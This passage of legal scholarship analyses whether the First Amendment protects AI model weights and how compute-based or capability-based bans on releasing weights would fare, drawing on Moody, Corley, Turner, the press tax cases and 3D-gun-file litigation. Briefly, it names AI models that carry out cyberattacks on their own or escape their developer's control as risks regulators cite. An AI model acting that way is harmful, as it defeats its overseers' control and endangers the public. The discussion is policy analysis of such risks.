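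Paradis relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited large social media companies' ability to remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". A company can do this with algorithms and on a vast scale. Paradis sees no principled reason to protect the editing of a news feed but not the editing of a training set.

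He answers the objection that nobody can read weights by pointing out that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable either. Nearly all electronic speech travels in a form that a machine has to decode. He concedes that a language model transforms its source material far more than a music file does, and that weights do not express an idea as a sentence does. But the Supreme Court protects instrumental music, which has no literal meaning, and digital images, which also need decoding.

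### Why Paradis reverses the usual ranking

Paradis thinks laws targeting the size, development or dissemination of language models should face strict scrutiny. He compares a rule about model size to a rule about an image's resolution or the tone of a piece of music, which he thinks would also have to survive strict scrutiny. He is less concerned about rules aimed at "hazardous uses and capabilities", and says existing doctrine would support a law against AI systems producing instructions for making illegal drugs.

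The reversal gives the capability version of the statute only limited help. Paradis's examples of acceptable laws mostly concern what a running system does, or the algorithms that operate it. A ban on publishing the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon still restricts the dissemination of a language model, so his argument would subject it to strict scrutiny too. Under that test, the capability version would have an advantage on tailoring, because the government could point to a specific danger in each model it stopped, whereas a compute ban would also stop very large models that had never shown a dangerous ability.

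Regulating the algorithms instead, as Paradis suggests, would achieve little. The code that runs a language model can be short and is often public. The same code can run a model that writes sonnets or one that explains how to grow a pathogen, and most of the difference is in the weights. His distinction between data and instructions is sound computer science, but a government worried about a model's abilities has good reason to regulate the data.

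Paradis's treatment of size is also hard to reconcile with precedent. Music is fully protected speech, yet in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny when it upheld New York City's content-neutral control over the volume of concerts in Central Park. *Moody* did not settle the level of scrutiny, because the majority thought the Texas law would fail even the intermediate test. A judge could therefore accept everything Paradis says about curation and still review a compute threshold as content-neutral.

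Paradis also limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a model trained on protein structures or Go moves gets the same protection as any scientific data. His argument about pure speech might therefore not cover a small model specialized in designing viruses.

### Music files and curated datasets

Unreadability alone cannot settle whether the First Amendment protects weights, because a rule that denied protection to anything people cannot read in its raw form would let a legislature ban music files. Rozenshtein avoids that result by protecting the people who want to play the game or hear the song, but that makes protection depend on what the file produces, and a model's weights produce text that people read. Requiring a particular message would also exclude protected expression. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court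 said that speech needs no "narrow, succinctly articulable message", since otherwise the First Amendment would not cover Jackson Pollock's paintings. The argument from unreadability may also weaken if researchers learn to interpret weights well, because publishing them could then become an ordinary way to share scientific findings.

The better argument against protecting weights is that nobody selected the particular content a model will produce. This matters more than whether people can read the weights. Musicians chose the recording in a music file, and every working player reproduces it, whereas a developer who publishes weights has not chosen what the model will write for a stranger who has retrained it. Video games are closer to models because the player affects what happens, but their designers have traditionally written the characters, the dialogue and the rules.

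Curation has the opposite problem, because it could make almost any trained system into speech. An engineer who builds an automatic braking system might choose thousands of hours of road footage, discard the bad recordings and give extra weight to footage of children running into traffic. Those choices take judgment and even reflect values. But the finished system is not a compilation of that footage, and a safety regulator can test it without facing strict scrutiny. Paradis could answer that road footage is not pure speech, as books and articles are. But emails are pure speech, and few people would call a spam filter speech because it was trained on a curated collection of them.

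The social media companies in *Moody* also showed their compilations to readers, who saw some posts and not others. Someone who downloads weights does not receive the training data and cannot reliably reconstruct it. The majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behavior, without applying the platform's own standards. By analogy, a developer who trains a model to express a particular political outlook has a much stronger First Amendment claim than one who gathers as much text as possible to make the model more capable.

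In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. The Court said there was a strong argument that such information is speech. Salespeople could read those records and tailor their pitch to each doctor. A person can't learn anything comparable from weights without a computer to run or analyze them, so *Sorrell* only partly supports Paradis.

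### What courts have said about AI output

The best-known ruling on the subject came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, who was fourteen, killed himself after months of intimate and sexualized exchanges with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother sued, and the company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in central Florida let much of the case go ahead. According to the Free Speech Center, she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive it.

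Courthouse News reported that Conway said the company's language models are not speech, but the words it quoted from her order do not go that far. She complained that the defendants had listed other protected media without showing how a chatbot resembled them. She left the question open for a later stage, but the case settled first, in January 2026 (Dobson Santiago 2026, *The Listener's First Amendment*), so no appeals court reviewed her order.

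TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes the reasoning in Conway's order as flying "in the teeth of law and logic", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also concludes that she was wrong. In a brief filed in the case a month after the order, EFF (2025) and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that making and using a model's outputs involves several forms of speech. Conway drew in part on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, where Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Barrett was asking about a tool that removes posts, and she did not answer the question.

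A Georgia court took a different approach the same month. Radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT generated a made-up story that he was an embezzler. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company, partly because Walters could not show "actual malice", a standard that the First Amendment imposes when public figures sue over speech. Dobson Santiago points out that she applied ordinary defamation law as though the output were a publisher's speech, without deciding whether it was.

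Neither judge considered weights, and a ruling on output would not settle their status. A court could treat a model's output as speech but its weights as a machine, like the press that prints a newspaper. It could also decide that a chatbot's answers are nobody's expression and still protect a researcher who publishes weights for colleagues to study. A strong right to receive AI output would help someone challenging a release ban, but the challenger would have to show why access to a hosted model was not enough.

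### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, its size and whether it contains personal information. The law has no compute threshold or capability test. Elon Musk's xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), and asked the federal trial court for central California to block the law during the case.

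In an argument that resembles Paradis's, xAI said that by targeting the data, California was indirectly trying to influence the viewpoints xAI's models express. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the company's request on March 4, 2026, in an opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length. He found nothing in the statute suggesting an attempt to steer outputs. He considered the disclosures probably commercial speech because they help customers compare products, so he applied a form of intermediate scrutiny. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not that it was likely to win.

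AB 2013 requires a company to publish statements in plain English on its website, and that requirement regulates speech whatever the legal status of the product described. Bernal therefore did not have to decide whether choosing training data is an expressive act or whether the finished weights are speech. The law would apply whether xAI published its weights or kept them private.

xAI took its appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on November 18, and the court had published no decision by November 28, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. A ruling could still affect the compute triggers now in state law, because crossing 10^26 operations mostly obliges a developer to publish things. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the Ninth Circuit has been more suspicious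 of laws that make companies give opinions on contested subjects than of laws that ask for facts. It blocked a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. A developer might compare that duty to writing a report on catastrophic risk. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the institute's brief in the appeal, favors relaxed review for laws that give the public accurate information about products. Even a broad ruling for xAI would concern what the government can make a developer publish, and not what it can stop a developer from publishing.

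### When the choice of trigger matters most

If weights are not speech, both versions of the statute probably survive. If Paradis is right about strict scrutiny, both are likely to be struck down, though the capability version has a better chance of surviving. The trigger matters most if courts give weights partial protection, because a judge might then find one version content-neutral and the other content-based.

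Existing decisions on software make that middle position the most likely. *Junger* pointed to intermediate scrutiny for source code, and in *Corley* the Second Circuit treated DVD-decryption code as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was content-neutral and aimed at what the code did. Salib and colleagues offer intermediate scrutiny as a fallback if judges find anything expressive in weights. In the Third Circuit, the answer may depend on the evidence in each case. Defense Distributed lost there because it had not supplied enough facts to show that its code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). To do better, an AI developer would need evidence of what people learn from the weights themselves, such as published research by scientists who had studied the model's internal workings.

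## The case for a compute trigger as a neutral rule about size

The best argument for a compute trigger is that officials could apply it without looking at anything a model writes. If a model trained only on poetry and a model trained only on chemistry journals took the same number of operations to train, the law would cover both or neither. Paradis thinks a rule about size should face strict scrutiny anyway, but a court that gives weights only partial protection would ask whether the rule depends on content, and on its face a compute trigger does not.

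*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says that training compute is easy to measure and verify, and that developers can estimate it before training begins. It contrasts the compute figure in Executive Order 14110 with the order's main definition, which required subjective judgments about what a model could do. Officials should get the same compute total from the same hardware records, whatever they think of a chatbot's politics.

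Developers also couldn't escape the rule by changing what their models say. In the TikTok case, the U.S. Supreme Court counted it as a sign of neutrality that the company could not avoid or soften the law's effects by altering its speech. A developer that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations could remove every biology paper from the training data, train a replacement with the same amount of compute, and still be forbidden to publish the weights. Under the capability version of the statute, publishing the replacement's weights would probably be legal. That gives developers a sensible incentive for safety, but it also makes the law's application depend on what the model can say.

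The Scientific American opinion article *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* compares a government limit on AI computation to a city noise ordinance. A city can cap the volume of all amplified outdoor music, but not of one genre alone. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, which resembles a lower volume limit for one genre. By that comparison, a single threshold for all models is legally safer.

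The article also gives the opposing argument that, because people use large models to produce prose, images and music, a cap on computation would do more than incidental harm to expression. That is a good reason to examine how much speech the law burdens, but it doesn't make the law content-based. The Supreme Court reviewed New York's volume limit for outdoor concerts as a neutral rule, even though such a limit burdens almost nothing except music.

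### Cable operators and the *Turner* case

*Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court precedent on laws that treat some speakers differently from others. In 1992, Congress had required cable systems to set aside some of their channels for local broadcast stations. It feared that cable companies would drive those stations out of business, leaving the 40 percent of Americans who didn't have cable with no free television. The cable industry argued that Congress had favored broadcasters' speech over cable companies' speech, so strict scrutiny should apply.

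Five justices disagreed, finding that the law distinguished between programmers by how they delivered their programs, regardless of what the programs said. A special characteristic of cable also justified the difference, because the wire into a subscriber's home gave one company control over most of what appeared on the television set and let it shut a broadcaster out. Under *Turner*, a law that favors some speakers gets strict scrutiny if it reflects a preference for what they say, but usually not if it rests on a feature of the medium.

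Part of a weight release ban fits this reasoning easily, because the ban restricts how a developer distributes a model but still lets the developer sell access to it through its own servers. The compute threshold is harder to fit, because a government would have to name a special characteristic of large training runs that justifies restricting only their developers. *Turner* concerned cable television, so it applies to training runs only by analogy.

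### Newspapers, magazines and cable bills

The main objection to the analogy is that only a handful of developers would cross the threshold, and the Supreme Court has been suspicious of laws that burden a few large speakers, mostly in cases about taxes on the press.

In 1971 Minnesota began taxing the ink and paper that newspapers used. In 1974 the legislature exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publication used in a year. Only 11 publishers, producing 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, owed any tax that year. One of them, the Minneapolis Star & Tribune Company, paid $608,634 of the $893,355 that the state collected, or about 68 percent.

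The company sued for a refund and won. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court objected that the tax singled out the press and that the exemption singled out a few members of it. The Court had no evidence that the legislature wanted to punish anyone, and said it needed none. A legislature that taxes everyone at a crippling rate will lose votes, but it has less to fear when it taxes 11 publishers, and the threat of a higher rate can discourage them from criticizing the government. Minnesota replied that large papers imposed greater social costs and could better afford to pay. The Court doubted that the state was concerned about fairness, since Minnesota gave small businesses in other trades no comparable break. It thought the tax had begun to look like "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers".

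An older case from Louisiana shows how a government can use a numerical threshold to single out its critics. In the 1930s the state taxed the advertising income of newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000. Like a compute threshold of 10^26, that figure did not refer to subject matter. The tax fell on 13 papers and spared more than a hundred smaller ones. All but one of the 13 had opposed Senator Huey Long, who helped distribute a circular to legislators calling the tax "a tax on lying". The Supreme Court struck it down in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936).

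In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a sales tax that exempted newspapers, along with religious, professional, trade and sports journals. The *Arkansas Times*, a general-interest monthly with a circulation of about 28,000, had to pay the tax. It may have been the only magazine in the state that did, though the state said there were up to two others. The Court found the Arkansas tax worse than Minnesota's because officials had to examine what a magazine published to decide whether it owed the tax.

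The compute version of the hypothetical statute avoids that defect. Several of the actual laws and bills may not, because they combine the compute figure with a requirement that the model be general-purpose. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers models designed for "generality of output". Arkansas also burdened a general publication and exempted specialized ones. A developer whose enormous model wrote only computer code might have to argue with officials about whether its output was general enough for the law to apply. The government could answer, probably with good reason, that Arkansas listed favored subjects while the bill lists none. But that dispute would still be about output, and it would not arise if the trigger only counted operations.

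The U.S. Supreme Court limited these decisions in *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991). Arkansas had extended its general sales tax to cable television but still exempted newspapers and magazine subscriptions, and for about two years it did not tax satellite television either. The Court upheld the tax against the First Amendment challenge in an opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had also written *Minneapolis Star*. She explained that a tax on a small number of speakers is dangerous because it may affect only a limited range of views. The Arkansas tax reached about 100 cable systems carrying a wide variety of programs, and it was part of a general tax that also applied to electricity, ice and hotel rooms. She concluded that taxing speakers differently raises no First Amendment problem unless the tax is aimed at particular ideas or threatens to suppress them.

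Justice Thurgood Marshall complained in dissent that the majority had made everything depend on whether the group was too small, without explaining which media were entitled to equal treatment.

### A threshold that a handful of developers cross

By numbers alone, a compute ban looks more like the taxes the Court struck down than the one it upheld. The taxes it struck down fell on too few publishers, 11 in Minnesota and 13 in Louisiana. A release ban that reached half a dozen AI companies would affect even fewer speakers. The Arkansas sales tax, which the Court upheld, was a general law that happened to include speakers, whereas Congress would have written the compute ban for AI developers, and specifically for those with the biggest projects.

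The government's best reply is that this burden has a different purpose from Minnesota's tax. Minnesota wanted revenue and could have raised the same money by taxing businesses generally, but a government worried about very large models can't reduce the danger by regulating small ones. The threshold also applies to each model separately, so a company that has trained one model above it can still publish the weights of all its smaller ones.

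The U.S. Supreme Court's TikTok decision strengthens the reply. The law named a single company, the smallest group possible, yet the justices applied only intermediate scrutiny because the company had a "special characteristic," a phrase they took from *Minneapolis Star*. A law that covers few companies is therefore suspect, but a good explanation can overcome the suspicion. But the Court stressed "the inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry. An AI developer would quote that passage and add that Congress based the TikTok law on one company's ties to China, which large American developers don't have.

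The TikTok statute names TikTok and also lets the President designate other apps controlled by foreign adversaries if the companies behind them run services with more than a million monthly users. It excludes companies whose apps exist mainly for posting product, business or travel reviews. TikTok argued that this exclusion was content-based, but the Court declined to decide because the exclusion had no bearing on the part of the law that named TikTok. An AI statute that combined a neutral compute threshold with an exemption for, say, medical or educational models would invite the same argument, and the Court might have to answer it.

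### User and revenue thresholds for social media

Florida and Texas both used size thresholds in the social media laws that led to *Moody*. Florida's 2021 law covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide. Its sponsor spoke of "big tech oligarchs" silencing conservatives. The trial judge thought this motive meant the entire law should face strict scrutiny.

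The Eleventh Circuit rejected that part of the ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Attorney General, State of Florida* (2022). Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that covering only the largest platforms did not by itself require strict scrutiny, because the legislature might have chosen them for a special characteristic such as market power. In his reading, laws that distinguish among speakers have no separate test, and the distinction matters when it reveals a preference about content or viewpoint.

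Florida still lost most of the appeal. The court found that the limits on moderating posts probably violated the First Amendment because they interfered with the platforms' editorial judgment. A neutral threshold determines who must obey a rule, but the rule can still fail for other reasons.

The history of the Florida law supports the fears behind *Minneapolis Star*. As first enacted, the law excluded any company that owned a theme park, which protected Disney. The legislature repealed the exclusion in 2022, after Disney executives had criticized another Florida law. A compute trigger counts only operations, so it has no obvious place for such a favor unless lawmakers add exceptions.

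Texas's law applied to platforms with more than 50 million active users. The Fifth Circuit upheld it in September 2022 and lifted the order that had blocked it, according to Inside Privacy's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Texas Law Restricting Online Censorship*. The two appeals courts disagreed sharply about platforms' rights, but neither struck down a law on the ground that it applied only to the largest companies.

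In *Moody*, the Supreme Court vacated both judgments because the lower courts had not properly analyzed the challenges to the laws as a whole. The Fifth Circuit ruled again that November, and Calvert (2024), in *Rebuked by the Supreme Court, Fifth Circuit Now Is Making Life Rough on NetChoice*, expected the new opinion to make the platforms' fight longer and harder. Judges can still use Newsom's reasoning about thresholds, but they don't have to follow it.

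### A number chosen because of what models can say

To answer the press tax cases, a government has to explain what is special about large training runs. The obvious explanation is that they produce more capable models, some of which might output instructions for making weapons. A challenger will reply that the 10^26 threshold is then just a stand-in for content.

Plenty of evidence supports the challenger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls compute a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Executive Order 14110 used its compute figure only as a placeholder under a definition about dangerous capabilities. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 went further, covering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match the general performance of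 such a model from 2024. The drafters evidently cared about performance and used compute to identify the models that had it.

Under *Reed*, a neutrally worded law is still content-based if the government adopted it because it disagreed with the message, or if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says. The first ground doesn't describe a ban aimed at weapons instructions, since a government that wants to keep a pathogen recipe off the internet is worried that the recipe is correct. A compute trigger is more open to challenge on the second ground.

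Statements by individual legislators probably won't settle the matter. The Eleventh Circuit followed *O'Brien* and refused to condemn the Florida law for its sponsors' speeches, though it left open whether a court could ever use such history to find that a law targets a viewpoint. Findings written into the statute are riskier. In *Sorrell*, the prescription-records case, Vermont's legislature had declared in its findings that drug marketers' messages were "often in conflict with the goals of the state", and the Supreme Court used this as evidence that the law was content-based. *Turner* was close on this point, with four justices concluding that the cable law was content-based because Congress had praised local news and educational programming in its findings.

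Whether a rule is content-neutral depends most on how the harm it targets comes about. Noise keeps the neighbors awake whatever the band is playing, and China could collect Americans' data whatever videos they watched. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court treated a Massachusetts law that kept people away from the entrances of abortion clinics as content-neutral because crowds block a doorway whatever they are saying, though it struck the law down for restricting too much speech. The Court added that the law would not have been neutral if the state had been concerned with how listeners reacted to the speech. Help with a biological weapon causes harm when someone reads and follows it. If preventing that harm is the government's only reason for the threshold, a judge could apply *McCullen* and find the law content-based despite its wording.

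A government could avoid that result by relying on harms that don't pass through a reader, such as a model that carries out cyberattacks itself or escapes its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act already includes both in its definition of catastrophic risk. The government could also argue that it is restricting the most advanced models because it doesn't know what they can do, since they can have abilities that nobody predicted before training and that nobody may recognize even afterward. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the challenger will ask what the government is afraid of finding, and if the answer is a recipe, the reason for the law refers to content again.

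Most legislatures will have several reasons for a law. The government defended the TikTok law partly by citing data collection and partly by arguing that China might secretly alter what Americans saw, which is much closer to a concern about content. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide which level of scrutiny applies to a law with both kinds of justification. For the sake of argument, it accepted the challengers' proposed test, which asks whether Congress would have passed the law for the neutral reason alone, and found that the record supported that conclusion. A compute ban might pass the same test if it were backed by hearings on autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, but probably not if the hearings dealt only with biology.

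A court that reaches the question would probably treat a bare compute threshold as content-neutral, because judges begin with the text, the text doesn't refer to any subject matter, and at least some of the feared harms don't depend on anyone reading anything. This prediction is weakest for a statute like the hypothetical one, whose stated purpose is to stop the spread of help with biological weapons. Even a neutral law would face intermediate scrutiny, and the government would have to show that the threshold corresponds to a real danger.

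### Thresholds set in dollars

Money thresholds are harder to defend, and revenue thresholds are the hardest. Suppose two companies each want to publish the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. One has $10 billion in annual revenue and the other has none. A ban that applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue would stop the first release and allow the second, though a terrorist could do the same damage with either model. To justify that difference, the government would need a version of Minnesota's argument that the biggest publishers can best afford the burden, which the U.S. Supreme Court found unpersuasive.

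Revenue makes more sense as a trigger for duties that cost money to carry out. The federal wage and hour law exempts some small newspapers, and larger ones challenged that exemption as discrimination. The Court upheld it in *Mabee v. White Plains Publishing Co.* (1946), and in *Leathers* O'Connor cited the case to show that unequal burdens on speakers do not by themselves raise First Amendment concerns. The FRONTIER Act would require only rich developers to pay for yearly audits, which is easy to defend on the same ground. The bill's emergency orders against deployment would apply regardless of revenue, which suits their purpose better.

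Training cost falls between compute and revenue as a trigger, because it is a property of the model but changes with the market. SB 1047's $100 million floor made no difference in the short term, since a run of more than 10^26 operations already cost more than that, but it would have excluded more models as prices fell. The amendment that added the floor followed complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, and a state defending it might say that it wanted to protect small developers. Arkansas made a similar argument when it claimed that its exemptions helped "fledgling" publishers. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that rich trade journals got the exemption while struggling general magazines did not. A cost floor has the same flaw, because even the largest company in the industry could use it for any model that cost less than the floor to train.

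## The case for a capability trigger as a rule about function

A capability trigger would block the release of a dangerous model however little it cost to train, but it looks content-based because it names a subject, such as biological weapons. Supporters answer that the law concerns what the weights do when someone runs them, regardless of what they might express. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein made this argument for SB 1047 in Lawfare, adding that courts had repeatedly upheld such restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. Their most useful precedent concerns a program for unlocking DVDs.

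### DeCSS and the skeleton key

Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could read them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online worked out how to defeat it, and Johansen posted a program called DeCSS on his website. Eric Corley published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, a magazine about breaking computer security. That November he wrote an article about DeCSS for its website and included the program, as both source code and object code. He testified that leaving it out would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture".

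The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids offering the public any technology primarily designed to bypass controls on access to copyrighted works. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to stop posting DeCSS and to stop knowingly linking to sites that had it.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted much of Corley's argument about code. It agreed that programmers exchange ideas in code as musicians do in notes, and that a novel written in 0s and 1s would still be a novel. The court also found undisputed evidence that experienced programmers can read object code, though *Bernstein* had left open whether they could.

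Corley still lost, because the court found the order content-neutral. His lawyers had argued that the law singled out a topic, techniques for getting around CSS. The court replied that the order reached DeCSS only because the program could make a computer unlock a DVD, and that this ability is not speech. It compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, where a few of the keys happen to have slogans on them. The order passed intermediate scrutiny because preventing unauthorized access to films was a substantial interest and Corley had suggested no narrower way to prevent instant worldwide distribution.

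Kaplan had also dealt with the difficulty that a program does nothing until somebody runs it. He accepted that when a court discusses a program's "function," it really means harm that other people may do with the program. But a program that defeats a security system can spread worldwide at once, and he thought it only rational to assume that someone would use it. The Second Circuit quoted this reasoning at length and agreed. A government defending a capability trigger could use almost the same argument, since anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly and pass them on.

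The comparison is limited because DeCSS did one job, and the copyright law mostly reached tools that had little other use or were marketed for bypassing copyright protections. A large language model that can help with a weapon can also translate a contract or tutor a child in algebra, and a ban on releasing its weights denies those uses to people who need their own copy. This makes the ban's tailoring harder to defend than the tailoring in *Corley*, though it doesn't make the ban content-based.

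### Files that print a gun

The closest modern cases are about computer files for making guns. In May 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed test-fired the Liberator, a plastic pistol made on a 3D printer, and posted the design files. The State Department ordered the files taken down under its arms export rules, but *3D Printed Speech* (Huang, 2022) reports that people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The trial judge refused to block the rules while the case went on, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal without deciding whether the files were speech. The department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish, so the question was never decided in that suit.

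New Jersey then made it a crime to give an unlicensed person digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part. The law works like a small capability trigger because it covers files based on what a machine can do with them.

The Third Circuit ruled on the New Jersey law in February 2026, in the most recent appellate decision on gun files. It held that a court cannot assume the First Amendment covers a piece of code and has to look at five things:

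- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Judge Cheryl Ann Krause rejected the comparison of code to a musical score, which the Sixth Circuit had relied on in *Junger*. Playing music is always expressive, she wrote, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. A law against distributing ransomware does not violate the First Amendment simply because somebody had to write the ransomware. She also drew on decisions about aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass. In one of those decisions, the court contrasted the charts with a book about mushrooms, which it called pure thought and expression.

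Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain which of its files the law covered or what those files communicated. The court found the law's wording clear enough but did not decide whether the law was content-based. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the decision as both a new test and a new obstacle, and the obstacle may matter more to AI developers. Weights resemble object code, people mostly use them by running them, and few recipients learn anything from the numbers themselves. On those facts, a court applying the test's five factors could find that the First Amendment doesn't cover releasing weights at all. A developer with better evidence would get past that stage, and the judge would then have to decide whether the rule is content-neutral without guidance from the Third Circuit.

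Two weeks later, a federal judge in Florida called the test persuasive and denied temporary relief to CTRLPew, a distributor of gun files (Blackman and Flores, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). California had sued the company earlier that month (Bloomberg Government, *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge*, 2026).

Blackman and Flores, who represent Defense Distributed, want the U.S. Supreme Court to restore the rule in *Junger*, under which a judge considers what code can do only after accepting that it is speech. They add that the gun files "do not self-execute", because someone has to supply a printer, more software, materials and judgment to make a gun. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). If the justices take the case,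 their ruling could settle the first step of any lawsuit over weights.

### When the function is to tell somebody something

In *Corley*, the court contrasted DeCSS with recipes and blueprints, which have no practical effect until a person understands them and decides to act. AI developers will quote this passage against the government, because much of the harm people fear from language models also requires a person to read the model's explanation and act on it.

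*Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, which supplies the modern definition of a content-based law, makes this worse. Gilbert, a town in Arizona, let people put up ideological signs of up to 20 square feet for as long as they liked. Signs directing people to an event could be no larger than six square feet and had to come down within an hour of its end. A small church that used signs to advertise its services in borrowed buildings challenged the rules and won. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that some laws are obviously content-based because they name a subject, while others are more subtle, "defining regulated speech by its function or purpose". Courts apply strict scrutiny to both kinds. A government that defends a capability trigger by saying it regulates function is therefore using a word that *Reed* uses to describe content-based laws.

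The Supreme Court narrowed this in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin let businesses convert signs on their own premises to digital displays, but not billboards advertising things elsewhere. The Fifth Circuit had found the rule content-based because an official must read a sign to know which kind it is. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called that view too extreme, since the rule depended on where the sign stood in relation to the thing advertised and not on its message. But she added that a legislature cannot escape strict scrutiny by "swapping an obvious subject-matter distinction for a 'function or purpose' proxy".

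After *City of Austin*, a capability trigger is not content-based merely because testers have to read a model's answers. But to decide whether an answer gives material help with a biological weapon, testers must also judge whether its biology is correct and detailed enough to use, which is more of a problem. A working protocol would count as material help and a history of Soviet germ warfare would not, because of what each says. Supporters can reply that both sign cases were about the function of speech, while a capability trigger is about the function of a machine. That reply is fair when the machine breaks into a computer, but much less convincing when it only writes text.

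*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the most important case on this point. Federal law forbids giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign terrorist organizations. A group of Americans wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated terrorist organization, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The government argued that the law regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed because the law banned advice drawn from specialized knowledge but allowed general remarks, so whether the plaintiffs could speak to the group "depends on what they say". The Court therefore applied a more demanding standard than *O'Brien*'s.

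That description closely fits a weapons trigger, since testers also separate specialized help from general knowledge. The government still won in *Holder*, by six votes to three. Roberts deferred to the judgment of Congress and the State Department that any support, even training in peaceful methods, frees up a terrorist group's resources. He also stressed that people could still say anything they wanted about the group as long as they did not work with it or under its direction, and he declined to suggest that a ban on independent speech would survive. Publishing weights for anyone to download is much closer to independent speech than to training a known organization.

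Under *Sorrell*, the case about doctors' prescription records, a government also cannot avoid First Amendment scrutiny by conceding that model output is speech but arguing that weights are only a commodity. Vermont made the same argument about its records. As the Third Circuit reads *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court assumed the records were only a commodity and still struck down the law, because Vermont had restricted them to suppress marketing messages it disliked. The Court compared the law to a ban on trade magazines buying ink. By that reasoning, restricting weights because of the sentences they will produce burdens those sentences. However, Vermont was trying to quiet salespeople it found too persuasive, while a law about pathogens involves no such disagreement with a message. *Sorrell* therefore helps a developer argue that a weapons trigger is content-based, but it gives little reason to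 call the trigger viewpoint discrimination, which judges treat as worse.

The government's remaining reply is that the speakers in *Holder* and *Sorrell* were people, whereas no one chose the words a model will produce. A court that accepts this might decide that a chatbot's recipe is no one's speech. But *Corley* distinguishes recipes from code because a person has to understand a recipe before it can have any effect. That distinction doesn't depend on who wrote the recipe, and the reader may have a right to receive it.

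### Three capabilities

Arguments about "dangerous capabilities" in general hide how differently these cases apply to particular ones. The following classifications are predictions by analogy.

**Running a cyberattack as an agent.** A model might be able to take over a hospital's network by itself once someone gives it the target. Testers can measure this by building a practice network and seeing whether the model gets in. They don't have to judge the meaning of anything the model writes, and the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading it. The model's commands go to other computers, and *Corley* described a programmer's communication with a computer as never protected. Somebody has to start the attack, but the same opinion dismissed such momentary human action as unimportant. DeCSS and ransomware are close comparisons. A trigger confined to this capability would very likely count as content-neutral.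 But its drafters would have to avoid the phrase "assistance with cyberattacks", which would also cover a model that explains a software flaw to a student.

**Designing a pathogen as machine-readable data.** Some biological models produce strings of letters that stand for DNA or proteins. A synthesis machine can build a molecule from such a string even though its operator doesn't understand it, much as a 3D printer builds a gun part from a file. This supports the government's argument that a capability trigger regulates function.

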